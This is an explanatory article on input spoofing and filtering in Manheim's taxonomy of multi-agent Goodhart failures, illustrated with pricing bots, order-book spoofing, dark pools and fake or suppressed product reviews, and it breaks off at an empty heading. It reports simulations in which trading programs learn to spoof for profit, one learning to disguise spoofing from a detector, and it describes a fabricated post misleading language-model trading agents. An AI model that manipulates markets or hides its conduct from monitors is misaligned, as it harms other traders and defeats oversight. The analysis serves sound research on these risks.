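# Input spoofing and filtering: how one agent exploits another by falsifying or hiding its data

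## What input spoofing and filtering is, and how it relates to Goodhart's law

Input spoofing and filtering is a way for one agent to exploit another by tampering with the evidence it relies on. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs, provided the exploited agent collects data and uses it to try to raise or lower some number. Spoofing adds false evidence to the data, while filtering hides true evidence so that the exploited agent works from a distorted sample of what happened. Neither changes the exploited agent's software or aims. It carries on with its own task, but the outcome serves someone else. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists this as the fourth of five ways in which agents that optimize can fail because of other agents. Manheim calls the exploited agent the victim and the exploiting agent the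 opponent.

### A pricing bot

Suppose a bookseller uses a bot that sets the price of a book by multiplying the lowest rival price by 0.9983, so that the bookseller is always slightly cheaper than every rival. If two rivals ask $40 and $30, the bot charges $29.95. If the bookseller paid $20 for the copy, a sale makes a profit of $9.95.

To spoof the bot, a buyer who wants the book cheaply posts a fake listing at $10. The bot takes the lowest of three quotes and charges $9.98, so the bookseller loses $10.02 on the sale. To filter the bot's data instead, the rival who asks $30 could hide that listing from the bot but not from customers. The bot then reads only the $40 quote and charges $39.93. That is the lowest price in the bot's data, but the customers all go to the rival.

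The factor 0.9983 comes from a real case. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes watching two Amazon sellers reprice the same out-of-print textbook day after day. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Multiplied together, the factors give about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy was listed at the price in Eisen's title. Nobody was cheating, but Eisen and the people he talked to soon began thinking about how to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to the fifth significant digit. Manheim cites two readers' comments under Eisen's post for the idea that a buyer could extract discounts from badly built bots like these.

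Manheim reports no case of anyone doing this to a bot, but something very close happened to a company that used a written policy instead of an algorithm. In November 2014 Walmart announced that it would match the prices of online retailers, including Amazon. UPI (2014) reported that Walmart had to tighten the rules a week later because customers had set up fake Amazon listings and used them to buy $400 PlayStation 4 consoles for less than $100.

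### Goals, metrics and four Goodhart effects

The bookseller wants profit, but the bot targets a price just under the lowest quote, which usually goes along with profit and is much easier to compute. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the goal as what an agent wants, and the metric as the measurable stand-in that it optimizes because it doesn't know enough to act on the goal directly. A Goodhart effect is the collapse of the statistical relationship between the two when someone optimizes the metric. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

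Manheim and Garrabrant model a single regulator facing a system with many possible states. Each state *s* has a goal value *G*(*s*), which the regulator cannot see, and a metric value *M*(*s*), which it can. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and permits only states where *M*(*s*) is at least *c*. They distinguish four ways this can go wrong.

The regressional effect is the simplest, and can be modelled as *M* = *G* + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. A state with a very high metric value probably has both a high goal value and high noise. If the goal and the noise both have mean zero and the same variance, a state that scores 10 on the metric has an expected goal value of 5. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of metric avoids this, since any inexact metric diverges from its goal in the tail. The effect is fairly benign, because in this model an increase in *M* still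 means an increase in *G* on average, though by less than the increase in *M*.

In the extremal effect, selection pushes the system into unusual states where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal effect, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher who wants better-educated pupils alters their grades. In the adversarial effect, another agent with different goals breaks the relationship.

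The last of these differs from the other three because it specifies who does the damage but not how. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work through any of the other three, by making the noise worse, by steering the system into extreme states, or by intervening on its causes. The fake $10 listing fits all three descriptions to some degree. It is a large error in the bot's data, and it drags the bot into a range of prices where undercutting everyone is no longer profitable. The causal description seems the most exact. Quotes are informative because a seller who posts a price normally has to honour it, and the fake listing breaks that link because nobody is prepared to sell at $10.

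According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the taxonomy separates the cases usefully but doesn't fully formalise the problem, and later formal work has found that whether Goodhart's law holds depends on the tails of two distributions, that of the goal and that of the discrepancy between goal and metric. Intuitively, when the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the most extreme metric values are mostly discrepancy, so selecting hard on the metric does nothing for the goal. This matters for spoofing because a victim can hope to estimate the distribution of natural measurement error, but an opponent who can report any number chooses how extreme the errors are.

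### From one regulator to many optimizers

Manheim came to think that the 2018 taxonomy used the wrong roles for its adversarial cases. It had a regulator, who chooses a metric, and agents, who game it or respond to the incentives that the regulator sets. Those roles fit a ministry and its schools well enough, and they fit what Manheim later called the relatively straightforward cases, such as an owner of power plants who times maintenance shutdowns to move the prices that an electricity market computes by a known method, as Enron did. They do not fit two repricing bots on Amazon, because each side has its own goal and metric and neither regulates the other.

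In a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *some possible multi agent goodhart interactions*, Manheim complained that the treatment of adversaries in the joint paper leaned "far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing" and offered a list of five failures in its place. Manheim hoped the list was exhaustive and free of overlaps but was not sure of either, and had not yet turned the entries into models. Most of the examples involved humans. A preprint followed later that year, and the journal version in April 2019. The one-sentence definition of input spoofing and filtering is almost the same in the post and the later paper, but some of the other categories changed. Manheim classed the discovery of exploitable quirks in a victim's goal function as goal co-option in the post and as adversarial optimization in the later paper.

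Manheim uses poker to explain the change of frame. A bet carries information about cards that the other players cannot see, and a player may bet to mislead them. To play well, each player needs a model of the others, including their models of that player. No player sets the metric for everyone else, so Manheim defines a multi-agent failure without a regulator. It occurs when an agent that could have done well in some circumstances instead acts against its own interests because of what one or more other agents did. Two of the five failure modes do not require malice.

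1. Accidental steering: several agents change a shared system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so set off one of the single-agent failures. Manheim places the price spiral that Eisen watched here.
2. Coordination failure: agents clash even though their goals are compatible, for instance by spending on a bidding war the money that they needed to make use of the resource.
3. Adversarial optimization, which Manheim also calls adversarial misalignment: the victim has an incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system, and the opponent selects or creates real states of the world in which that model does badly.
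4. Input spoofing and filtering: the opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it.
5. Goal co-option: the opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite its reward function, its outputs or its stored data.

The third and fourth entries are similar, and people disagree about whether they are distinct, most visibly over spoofed orders in financial markets.

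### The three models of the fourth mode

Manheim defines input spoofing and filtering as attacks in which an opponent can supply filtered evidence or manufacture false evidence and put it into the victim's "training data stream". Three short models follow.

Model 4.1 is plain input spoofing. The victim receives public data about the present state of the world, which Manheim writes as *D*(*x*ᵢ|*t*), a set of events *x*ᵢ at time *t*. It builds a model from this data and uses the model to choose actions that return rewards *f*(*x*|*t*). The opponent can generate events of its own. It needs no access to the victim, only the ability to add entries to a record the victim reads, so fake reviews and poisoned training sets are natural examples. The victim then learns an accurate model of the true and forged events mixed together, rather than of the true events alone.

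The pricing bot is a simpler case because it doesn't learn. Its rule is fixed, and only the day's quotes change. Manheim still includes bots like it among the examples, so the category is broader than the phrase about training data suggests. It also includes falsifying the data a victim uses to make decisions.

In Model 4.2, active input spoofing, the victim uses active learning, which means it picks which data to collect next, usually by estimating where it would learn the most. The opponent can manipulate that estimate as well as the data, by crafting a source that looks unusually informative and so attracts the victim. For example, if the bookseller's bot can make only 20 lookups a day and uses them on the sellers whose prices change most often, an opponent whose fake listing changes price about every hour will soon take up most of the 20. Manheim's examples are honeypots, which are decoys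 built to attract attention, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Manheim also lists the comments on Eisen's post under this model, but they fit poorly because a bot that reads every quote on the page doesn't choose which data to collect, and Model 4.1 already covers that case.

Model 4.3, input filtering, has the same set-up as Model 4.1, except that the opponent hides true events and generates none, to alter the distribution of what the victim sees. Manheim's example is a financial firm that executes trades in private. The victim could check every item it receives, find them all genuine, and still end up with a false picture because of what the opponent hid.

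Filtering has its own model because an opponent may be able to hide data but not falsify it, or the reverse. Manheim made this point when a reviewer for the journal asked whether altering the distribution of the input data was simply a way of generating new data. He answered that in practice, an opponent who can hide true data sometimes cannot create arbitrary false data, or would find it prohibitively difficult, and that sometimes the opposite is true. Remark 10 of the published paper adds that in some classes of system, nobody can generate arbitrary false data points, but selective filtering can have similar effects. For example, an outsider cannot forge an entry in a database that accepts only cryptographically signed records, but someone who holds signed records may be able to withhold a few.

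How similar the effects of spoofing and filtering are depends on how the victim uses its data. For example, a bot that charges the average of its rivals' quotes will charge $35 if those quotes are $30 and $40. An opponent can lower the price to $30 either by adding a fake quote of $20 or by hiding the true quote of $40. The original bot, however, charges the minimum quote. A fake quote can only lower its price and hiding a quote can only raise it, so filtering doesn't help a buyer who wants a discount. Even with the averaging bot, hiding quotes can only move the price within the range of the true quotes, while fake quotes can move it outside that range. Remark 10 is right that filtering can substitute for spoofing, but filtering is weaker, and how much it can change the result depends on how varied the true data are.

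Manheim's paper describes its three models of input spoofing and filtering (4.1 to 4.3) only in words, though it gives equations for the metric and goal in some of the other failure modes. In the first model of adversarial optimization, for example, the victim's goal is a quantity *x*, but it sees only a reading *X*, drawn from a normal distribution around *x* with variance σ²(*y*). The opponent's goal is −*x*, and it can observe *y*. The opponent selects states where *y* makes the readings noisy, so a victim that selects high values of *X* is mostly selecting noise. A reader can put numbers into this model and calculate the victim's loss. The three verbal models specify no metric or goal for either side, so a reader can't use them to calculate how many false events an opponent needs or how much hiding the victim could detect.

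### Why it happens, and what does not stop it

Manheim says all five modes arise because the agents' models do not fully account for what other agents do. Designers often treat the behaviour of others as noise, or assume that no adversary exists. The pricing bot's model does not include sellers, so it cannot allow for one who lies. Its rule treats a quote as a fact about the market, like a thermometer reading of the weather.

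Better modelling would help, but Manheim argues that it cannot remove the vulnerability entirely. Every model simplifies, and modelling other agents takes a lot of computation. Two-player Texas hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible situations before anyone bets, and a third player raises the count more than a thousandfold. Betting adds more possibilities, and a careful player has to check each for deception. Markets are far more complex than poker. An agent that models its victim more accurately than the victim models it will therefore tend to find something to exploit. The argument is theoretical, with no experimental support, and it establishes that exploitable weaknesses exist but not how often an opponent will find one worth the effort.

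Goodhart effects come from optimizing a metric hard. Manheim grants that optimizing less hard can keep an agent from exploiting others or overshooting by accident, but claims that it does not defend the agent against an opponent who exploits it. An agent can optimize less hard by satisficing, which means settling for a result that is good enough, or by quantilizing, which means picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. For example, if the pricing bot chose at random among all prices slightly below the lowest quote, it would still sell the book for under $10, because the false number enters before the optimizing starts.

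Hard limits on the output work somewhat better. Eisen noted that neither Amazon seller's algorithm had a sanity check on its prices, and a rule never to sell below the $20 cost would have defeated the fake $10 listing. But the buyer could then post a fake listing at $21, and the bot would charge $20.96 and earn 96 cents instead of $9.95. A price floor therefore limits the loss from spoofing, but it doesn't help when the $30 listing is hidden, because that pushes the price up. Manheim is similarly cautious about formal safety guarantees for self-driving cars. Manheim told the same reviewer that these can work where engineers understand the physics, but that others could still manipulate a car that follows such rules so that it never reaches its destination. The paper predicts that designers who anticipate these failures can mitigate many of them but can't permanently eliminate any. Its suggestions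 include redesigned financial markets and agents that fail gracefully when someone exploits them.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call Manheim's paper the work most similar to their own but doubt that over-optimization captures every risk. They instead sort failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Two of the factors are information asymmetries, which include market spoofing, and multi-agent security, which includes secretly poisoning another agent's training data.

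## False orders and hidden trades in financial markets

Manheim takes examples of both spoofing and filtering from finance. A trader can spoof by placing orders purely to mislead other traders, or filter by hiding real trades from them. Researchers have estimated how much money false orders cost and who pays.

### Reading demand from the order book

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A trader adds to it by posting a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller asks. A trader who wants to deal immediately sends a market order instead, which takes the best price on the other side. A limit order stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it, and cancelling costs almost nothing.

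Traders study the order book because it helps them predict the price. If many more shares are waiting at the best bid than at the best ask, buyers seem keener than sellers and the price will probably rise. Traders often measure this with the volume imbalance, (*B* − *A*)/(*B* + *A*), where *B* is the volume at the best bid and *A* is the volume at the best ask. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) used Nasdaq data from October 2017 and found that market orders tend to go in the direction of the imbalance. For Intel, a market order to buy arrived about every 4 seconds when the imbalance was above 1/3, and about every 21 seconds when it was below −1/3. Google, Amazon and Baidu shares showed the opposite pattern. But in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) found the same pattern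 as Intel's in all six Nasdaq stocks examined for April 2023, including Amazon.

Suppose 100 lots are waiting on each side, so the imbalance is 0. A trader who wants to sell posts a small sell order, then adds a 200-lot order at the best bid that they intend to cancel. Ignoring the small sell order, *B* is now 300, *A* is 100, and the imbalance is 200/400 = 0.5, although real demand for the shares has not changed. Other traders see the imbalance, expect the price to rise, and send market orders to buy. Some of these fill the spoofer's sell order, and the spoofer cancels the 200 lots.

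Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions imply that this is a causal Goodhart effect. Imbalance usually predicts the price because real demand affects both, but the spoofer sets the imbalance directly. The price may still rise for a while because the victims' buying pushes it up.

Cartea and colleagues simulated a trader with five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares, in 30 lots of 300. Limit orders get a better price than market orders, but they fill only if a buyer arrives in time. Without spoofing, the trader sold an average of 6 lots through limit orders and 24 through market orders. With spoofing and no risk of a fine, the trader sold an average of 24 lots through limit orders and 15 through market orders. The total rose to 39 because other traders filled fake buy orders for 9 lots, and the spoofer had to resell those shares. Spoofing raised average revenue by about $3,600 and left the share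 price about 52 cents higher than it would have been. The simulation assumes that other traders keep trusting the order book. When spoofers can be caught and fined, the most profitable strategy is to spoof less as the expected fine rises, and eventually not at all.

### Who pays for it

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market to measure the harm to other traders. It has a single security whose true value fluctuates around 100,000, and either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who each see only a noisy estimate of that value. Some of them ignore the order book. They take their own estimate, add or subtract a random profit margin, and post that price. Others learn from recent orders how likely each price is to be accepted. A learner who wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price *P* will succeed as

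*f*(*P*) = (*T* + *S*)/(*T* + *S* + *R*),

where *T* is the number of recent bids at *P* or lower that led to a trade, *S* is the number of recent sell orders at *P* or lower, and *R* is the number of recent bids at *P* or higher that failed. The learner then chooses the *P* that maximizes its expected gain, which is *f*(*P*) times the difference between what the security is worth to it and *P*. For example, if *T* + *S* is 6 and *R* is 4, the estimated chance is 0.6. If a spoofer adds ten bids at *P* or higher and they go unfilled, the estimate falls to 6/20 = 0.3, so the learner thinks it has to bid more.

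The spoofer keeps buy orders for 200 units just below the best bid and moves them whenever the best bid moves. Apart from these orders, the order book is thin, with an average depth of 12 on each side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. Wang and colleagues assumed that the spoofer reacts instantly, so nobody trades against the fake orders.

They ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting. Both runs in a pair had the same traders, strategies, arrival times and true values, but the spoofer was active in only one, so any difference in the results came from spoofing. Spoofing raised prices in every environment they tried. The learners as a group lost an average of 184 in surplus (their total gains from trading) in the 28-trader markets and 238 in the 65-trader markets, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19 and 40. The net loss to ordinary traders was about 0.9% of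 the largest possible total surplus in the smaller market (18,389) and 0.5% in the larger (43,526).

The spoofer didn't gain much either. In a separate test, a trader bought one unit cheaply, waited, and sold it. Spoofing during the wait raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger. Most of the profit came from buying low and selling high, which the trader could do without spoofing. A spoofer with more units to sell might gain more.

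Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, found the same division between winners and losers in a different simulated market, with 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing hurt the fast traders and helped the others, presumably because the fast traders had been exploiting the others.

### Why traders keep reading the book

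If spoofing only hurts traders who learn from the order book, they could protect themselves by ignoring the book. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting traders choose new strategies with the spoofer present, then looking for equilibria, in which no trader can do better by switching. Fewer traders learned from the book, but in most environments some still did, because ignoring it would not have earned them more. The spoofer therefore still had traders to exploit. Learning is worth most when a trader's own information is poor and the market is calm enough for past orders to remain a good guide. The loss from spoofing is also fairly small for each trader. If all 28 traders in the smaller market were learners, a total loss of 184 would be less than 7 each, compared with a maximum possible surplus of about 657 each. Even with a spoofer, markets with learners had a higher total surplus than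 markets without them.

An exchange could make spoofing harder by hiding the best few price levels on each side of the book. To be visible, fake orders then have to be placed further from the current price, where they have less influence, and the spoofer can't easily see how many real orders stand in front of them. In the simulations, this made spoofing less common in most settings and eliminated it in some. But it also hides data from honest traders who learn from the order book. Hiding one or two levels left ordinary traders better off when the true value moved moderately, but in the most volatile market, hiding even a little did more harm than good. Wang and colleagues also tested spoofers who sent small orders to find the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk generally outweighed the gains.

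Traders can also defend themselves. Learners who ignored the second-best price level, where the fake orders sat, almost eliminated the price distortion. They gave up little, because most of the useful information is in the best bid and ask. A spoofer could respond by moving the fake orders to another level, but earned less from orders placed further from the best bid.

### Intent to cancel

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". García Arenas points out that the Act applies only to commodities markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission's broader definition of market manipulation also depends on intent.

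A cancelled order is weak evidence of spoofing on its own. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and half of all orders lasted less than a second. Prosecutors must therefore infer intent from a pattern of orders. In April 2015 the Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Shortly before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and quickly recovered, he had allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a falling market, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission held Sarao's orders responsible for significant imbalances in the order book, but later research has cast doubt on whether they caused the crash. Byrd reports that the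 Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone, including a settlement of $920 million.

Under the Commission's guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd notes that this may exempt a firm whose trading algorithm learns to spoof without anyone intending it to.

### Algorithms that find manipulation by themselves

Byrd showed in simulation that a trading program can learn to spoof without being told to. The program learned by trial and error, and its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request it sent to the exchange. It could buy, sell, post bids slightly below the current price, and cancel them. It learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Byrd had already trained a detector to recognize spoofing from sequences of 20 actions, using a trader hand-coded to spoof. Byrd then used the detector to reduce the program's reward whenever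 its behaviour looked like spoofing. The program stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

García Arenas's result is more general because it does not depend on a particular learning method. It concerns a market maker, a trader who posts offers to both buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The only inputs to the market maker's algorithm are the number of shares it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. Its objective is to maximize wealth, with a penalty for holding too many or too few shares. None of its available actions is manipulative in itself, but under certain conditions its best strategy for selling is to post a large buy order first and then the sell order.

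This works because sell orders fill faster in a buy-heavy book. For Intel in April 2023, a sell order at the best ask had a 24% chance of filling within five seconds if the book was buy-heavy and a 10% chance if it was sell-heavy. For every stock examined, García Arenas found that manipulation was optimal at some level of tolerance for inventory risk. Algorithms with a higher tolerance manipulated more often, and a narrower gap between the best bid and ask made manipulation less attractive. In an extension with two market makers, their algorithms could learn to coordinate their manipulation. All of this is a prediction from a model fitted to market data, and García Arenas did not observe any firm's algorithm manipulating Nasdaq.

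Learning algorithms can also find manipulation that needs no false orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program to trade over 21 steps, starting and ending with no shares. In their market, a trade of size *v* moves the price by an amount proportional to *v*^0.1, so splitting a purchase into small pieces moves the price much more than buying it all at once. Twenty purchases of one share raise the price by 20 units, while a single sale of 20 shares lowers it by only about 1.35. The program learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last, a strategy called pump-and-dump. It made a statistically significant profit at low and intermediate volatility, but not at the highest level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's share price.

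The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that the program discovered manipulation unprompted. Manipulating the price was the only way to make an expected profit in this market. The reward formula also credits the program with the value of whatever it buys at each step, and the program must sell at the end, so the set-up already favours buying first and selling last. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the program sold first instead.

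*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several simulations and concludes that spoofing by trading agents arises often, whether or not anyone intends it. One example is a model that learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. Byrd describes what appears to be the same work, in which the designers trained a spoofing program against a detector, so the example shows that programs can learn to hide spoofing, but not that they discover it unprompted. The studies are good evidence that an algorithm told only to maximize profit can learn to manipulate if manipulation is profitable and nothing penalizes it, but they don't show how often that happens in real markets.

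### Hidden trades

The private trades that Manheim classes as filtering can take place in a dark pool, a trading venue that does not display orders before they trade. Suppose again that the public book has 100 lots on each side, and a pension fund is trying to buy 200 more in a dark pool. Unlike in the spoofing example, the public book is missing real demand, so its imbalance is 0. It would be 0.5 if the fund had posted its order at the best bid.

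Hiding an order in a dark pool is legal, unlike spoofing. Traders generally have no duty to announce that they want to buy, and a large investor has a good reason not to, since other traders would push the price up before the investor had finished buying. US dark pools must report trades after they happen, so other traders eventually see the trade, but they miss the order when it would be most useful to them.

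García Arenas studies a similar choice on the Ethereum blockchain. Traders can send a transaction to a public pool, where others can see and attack it before it goes through, or to a private pool, which hides it. Only some of the participants who assemble new blocks can execute transactions from a private pool, so a private trade is less certain to happen. In the model, traders favour the public pool more as the share of these participants without private access grows. Traders who hide their data are trying to avoid becoming victims, so Manheim's word "opponent" describes them poorly, even though they leave everyone else with a less accurate picture.

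Hidden orders can worsen price discovery, so that market prices follow the true value less closely. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, prices were generally closer to the true value when traders could learn from the order book. Hiding several price levels made prices less accurate in markets with large shocks. The simulated exchange hid the same number of levels on both sides, which gives traders less data without favouring buyers or sellers. A fund that hides only its own buying, however, makes demand look weaker than it is. This distorts the price more when the fund knows a lot about the company's prospects, because other traders could have learned more from seeing its order.

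### False evidence or misleading trades

Manheim uses the term "momentum ignition" for examples of both adversarial optimization and input spoofing. In momentum ignition, a trader starts a price movement so that other traders join in, then profits from their reaction. In the adversarial optimization example, the trader makes real trades that change the price, and the victims misinterpret the change. In the input spoofing example, the trader posts orders and quickly cancels them.

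The journal reviewer who questioned the filtering model also objected that one example of input spoofing, judging by the reply the one about cancelled orders, belonged under adversarial optimization. In *Review Reports*, Manheim conceded that the difference was "admittedly small" but defended it with a hypothetical. Shares are trading at $5. Someone posts an order to buy a million shares at $10 in a market where none are for sale, and cancels it immediately. Another trader buys shares to fill that order, perhaps at an inflated price from the person who posted it. If the order had been genuine, the buyer would not have lost money. Manheim concluded that the evidence was false and that the buyer had not misinterpreted it.

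A useful test is whether the victim would have done well if the evidence had been true. In momentum ignition with real trades, the evidence is true and the victim loses anyway. The test is harder to apply to an order book, because a fake buy order is a real offer that anyone fast enough can accept until the spoofer cancels it. Other traders infer from it that someone wants to buy, and that inference is false. A manipulator who makes real purchases just to push up the price gives the same false impression.

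In García Arenas's model, the market maker sometimes posts a large misleading buy order and hopes that nobody accepts it, which is spoofing. At other times it hopes that someone does accept, because it can then quickly resell the shares in the buy-heavy order book it has created. Under Manheim's distinction, the first order would be input spoofing and the second would seem to be adversarial optimization, because the market maker wants the trade. Yet the two orders can look identical and affect other traders in the same way.

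Manheim defines adversarial optimization as exploiting a victim whose model of the opponent's influence is incomplete. By that wording, input spoofing is a special case, since a trader who doesn't allow for fake orders is such a victim. The separate category is still useful if it leads to different defences, and in markets it does to some extent. For example, exchanges could charge a fee for cancelling orders, which would make spoofing more expensive but wouldn't affect a manipulator who makes real trades and never cancels. Critics warn that such a fee would also discourage honest market makers.

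Some attacks involve both input spoofing and adversarial optimization. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes one fabricated post, which many trading agents based on language models read. The agents respond by placing genuine orders in the same direction. The paper argues that together these orders could have the same effect as momentum ignition, although its simulation does not model how they move the price. This is input spoofing for the agents, because the post is false. Other traders who react to the agents' orders are responding to real trades, so for them the attack is closer to adversarial optimization.

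## Fake and suppressed ratings

A product rating is usually just an average of stars, so the effects of spoofing and filtering are easier to calculate for ratings than for an order book. In Manheim's example, an attacker can put false reviews into a rating system (spoofing) or discourage reviews from the customers likely to be the least or most satisfied (filtering).

### Two ways to reach four stars

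Suppose a product has 100 honest reviews, 20 at each level from one to five stars, for an average of 3.0. The seller can raise the average to 4.0 by adding 100 fake five-star reviews, or by suppressing the 40 reviews that gave one or two stars.

| | Honest | Fakes added | Low reviews suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Two stars | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Three stars | 20 | 20 | 20 |
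| Four stars | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Five stars | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Total reviews | 100 | 200 | 60 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A program that recommends the product with the highest average will now pick this one over a rival with an honest 3.5.

After suppression, every remaining review is real. But as with the bot that averaged its rivals' quotes, hiding data cannot push the average above the best real value, so a product with only one- and two-star reviews cannot exceed 2.0. This limit hardly matters for a product with some real five-star reviews. The seller in the example could reach 4.5 by hiding 60 reviews, but would need to add 300 fake ones to get there by spoofing.

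Spoofing also increases a product's number of reviews, while filtering reduces it, which matters if the recommender takes that number into account. Some rating systems add a fixed number of imaginary average reviews to every product, so that a product with two lucky reviews doesn't top the list. With 100 imaginary three-star reviews added to each product, the spoofed product scores 3.67, the filtered one 3.38 and the honest rival 3.25 (if it has 100 real reviews), so both attacks still work, but filtering gains less.

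The available attacks depend on who runs the site. Anyone who can open accounts can post fake reviews on Amazon, but a seller there can't simply delete bad ones. A retailer with its own website can both post fake reviews and delete bad ones.

### When the seller chooses the error

In the regressional Goodhart effect, a metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. For ratings, this can be written as *M* = *G* + *X*, where *M* is the displayed average, *G* is the average that all buyers would give, and *X* is the difference. If nobody tampers with the reviews, *X* depends on which buyers happened to write one. A seller who adds or suppresses reviews controls *X*, so picking the top scores means picking the products with the most falsified ratings. This is an inference from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, since neither their paper nor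 Manheim's later one applies the regressional effect to ratings.

The example product's honest reviews have a standard deviation of about 1.4 stars, so an average of 100 of them is typically off by about 0.14 stars. Among 1,000 products with a true average of 3.0 and 100 honest reviews each, the highest rating would probably be about 3.5 by chance, so a single product with a rating falsified to 4.0 would rank above all of them.

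Collecting more data reduces random errors, but not an error that the seller keeps adding to. If the errors are random, a higher score still means a better product on average, but if the sellers with the worst products falsify the most, a higher score could mean a worse product.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers openly buy fake reviews on black markets, often through Facebook, by offering free products or commissions in return for five stars.

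In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) identified Amazon products with fake reviews by hand-collecting data from large private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. They then tracked those products' ratings, reviews, sales rank, advertising and prices on Amazon. With this method, they didn't have to guess from the text whether a review was fake, which is a common problem in research on fake reviews.

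They found that sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high average ratings. When sellers bought reviews, the products' average ratings and review counts rose significantly, but only briefly.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that fake reviews increased sales, because a seller may advertise more or cut prices in the same week. Sherry He and colleagues therefore used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy, which affected reviews for reasons unrelated to any one seller's plans. They concluded that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales.

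One reason a rating falls back is that honest reviews keep arriving. If the example product with 100 fakes receives 300 more honest reviews that average 3.0, its rating drops from 4.0 to 3.4. The seller has to keep buying fakes to stay at 4.0. The effect of suppression doesn't fade this way if the seller automates it, because the same rule removes the low reviews from each new batch.

### Fashion Nova and the law on reviews

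The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2022) alleged that the clothing retailer Fashion Nova used such a rule from late 2015 until November 2019. According to the complaint, announced in January 2022, the company's review software automatically posted four- and five-star reviews on its website and held the rest for approval. Fashion Nova approved none of the held reviews, and hundreds of thousands never appeared. The same rule would leave the example product with 40 reviews and an average of 4.5.

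Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million and to post all reviews of the products it was selling, with exceptions such as obscene or irrelevant ones. The case was the FTC's first about hiding negative reviews. The FTC (2025) later sent customers nearly $2.4 million in refunds. The refunds went to 148,351 recipients, and the median was $16 (Fox Business, *Retailer Fashion Nova suppressed negative online reviews, $2.4M going to customers*).

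The FTC alleged that Fashion Nova misrepresented its posted reviews as the views of everyone who had submitted one. This allegation did not require any posted review to be false. The agency also warned ten companies that manage reviews for retailers that it is illegal to avoid collecting or publishing negative reviews. The warning covers the tactic in Manheim's example, where the attacker discourages a review before anyone writes it.

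The FTC's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that it prohibits writing fake reviews, paying for positive ones and suppressing negative ones. The law firm Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The law is therefore stricter about filtering in reviews than in financial markets, where it allows hidden orders. This is presumably because shoppers expect a page of customer reviews to include the bad ones.

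Enforcement began slowly. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. In spring 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement they claimed would make children taller. According to National Law Review, the alleged tactics were rewards for five-star reviews, fake reviews by employees, and positive comments from fake social media profiles.

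In May 2026 the Department of Justice, on the FTC's behalf, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that allegedly created thousands of listings for home repair firms that did not exist. According to the FTC, the company posted fake five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. Dilution works because the average counts every review equally. Ten one-star reviews give an average of 1.0, but adding 90 fake five-star reviews raises it to 4.6.

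The largest settlement so far involves the fashion retailer Shein. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the order would bar the company from suppressing negative reviews. The FTC also accused Shein of misleading customers about delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so it is unclear how much of the $100 million relates to suppressed reviews. Shein admitted no liability, and in early December *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) still described the settlement as proposed.

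### Rigged votes on an AI leaderboard

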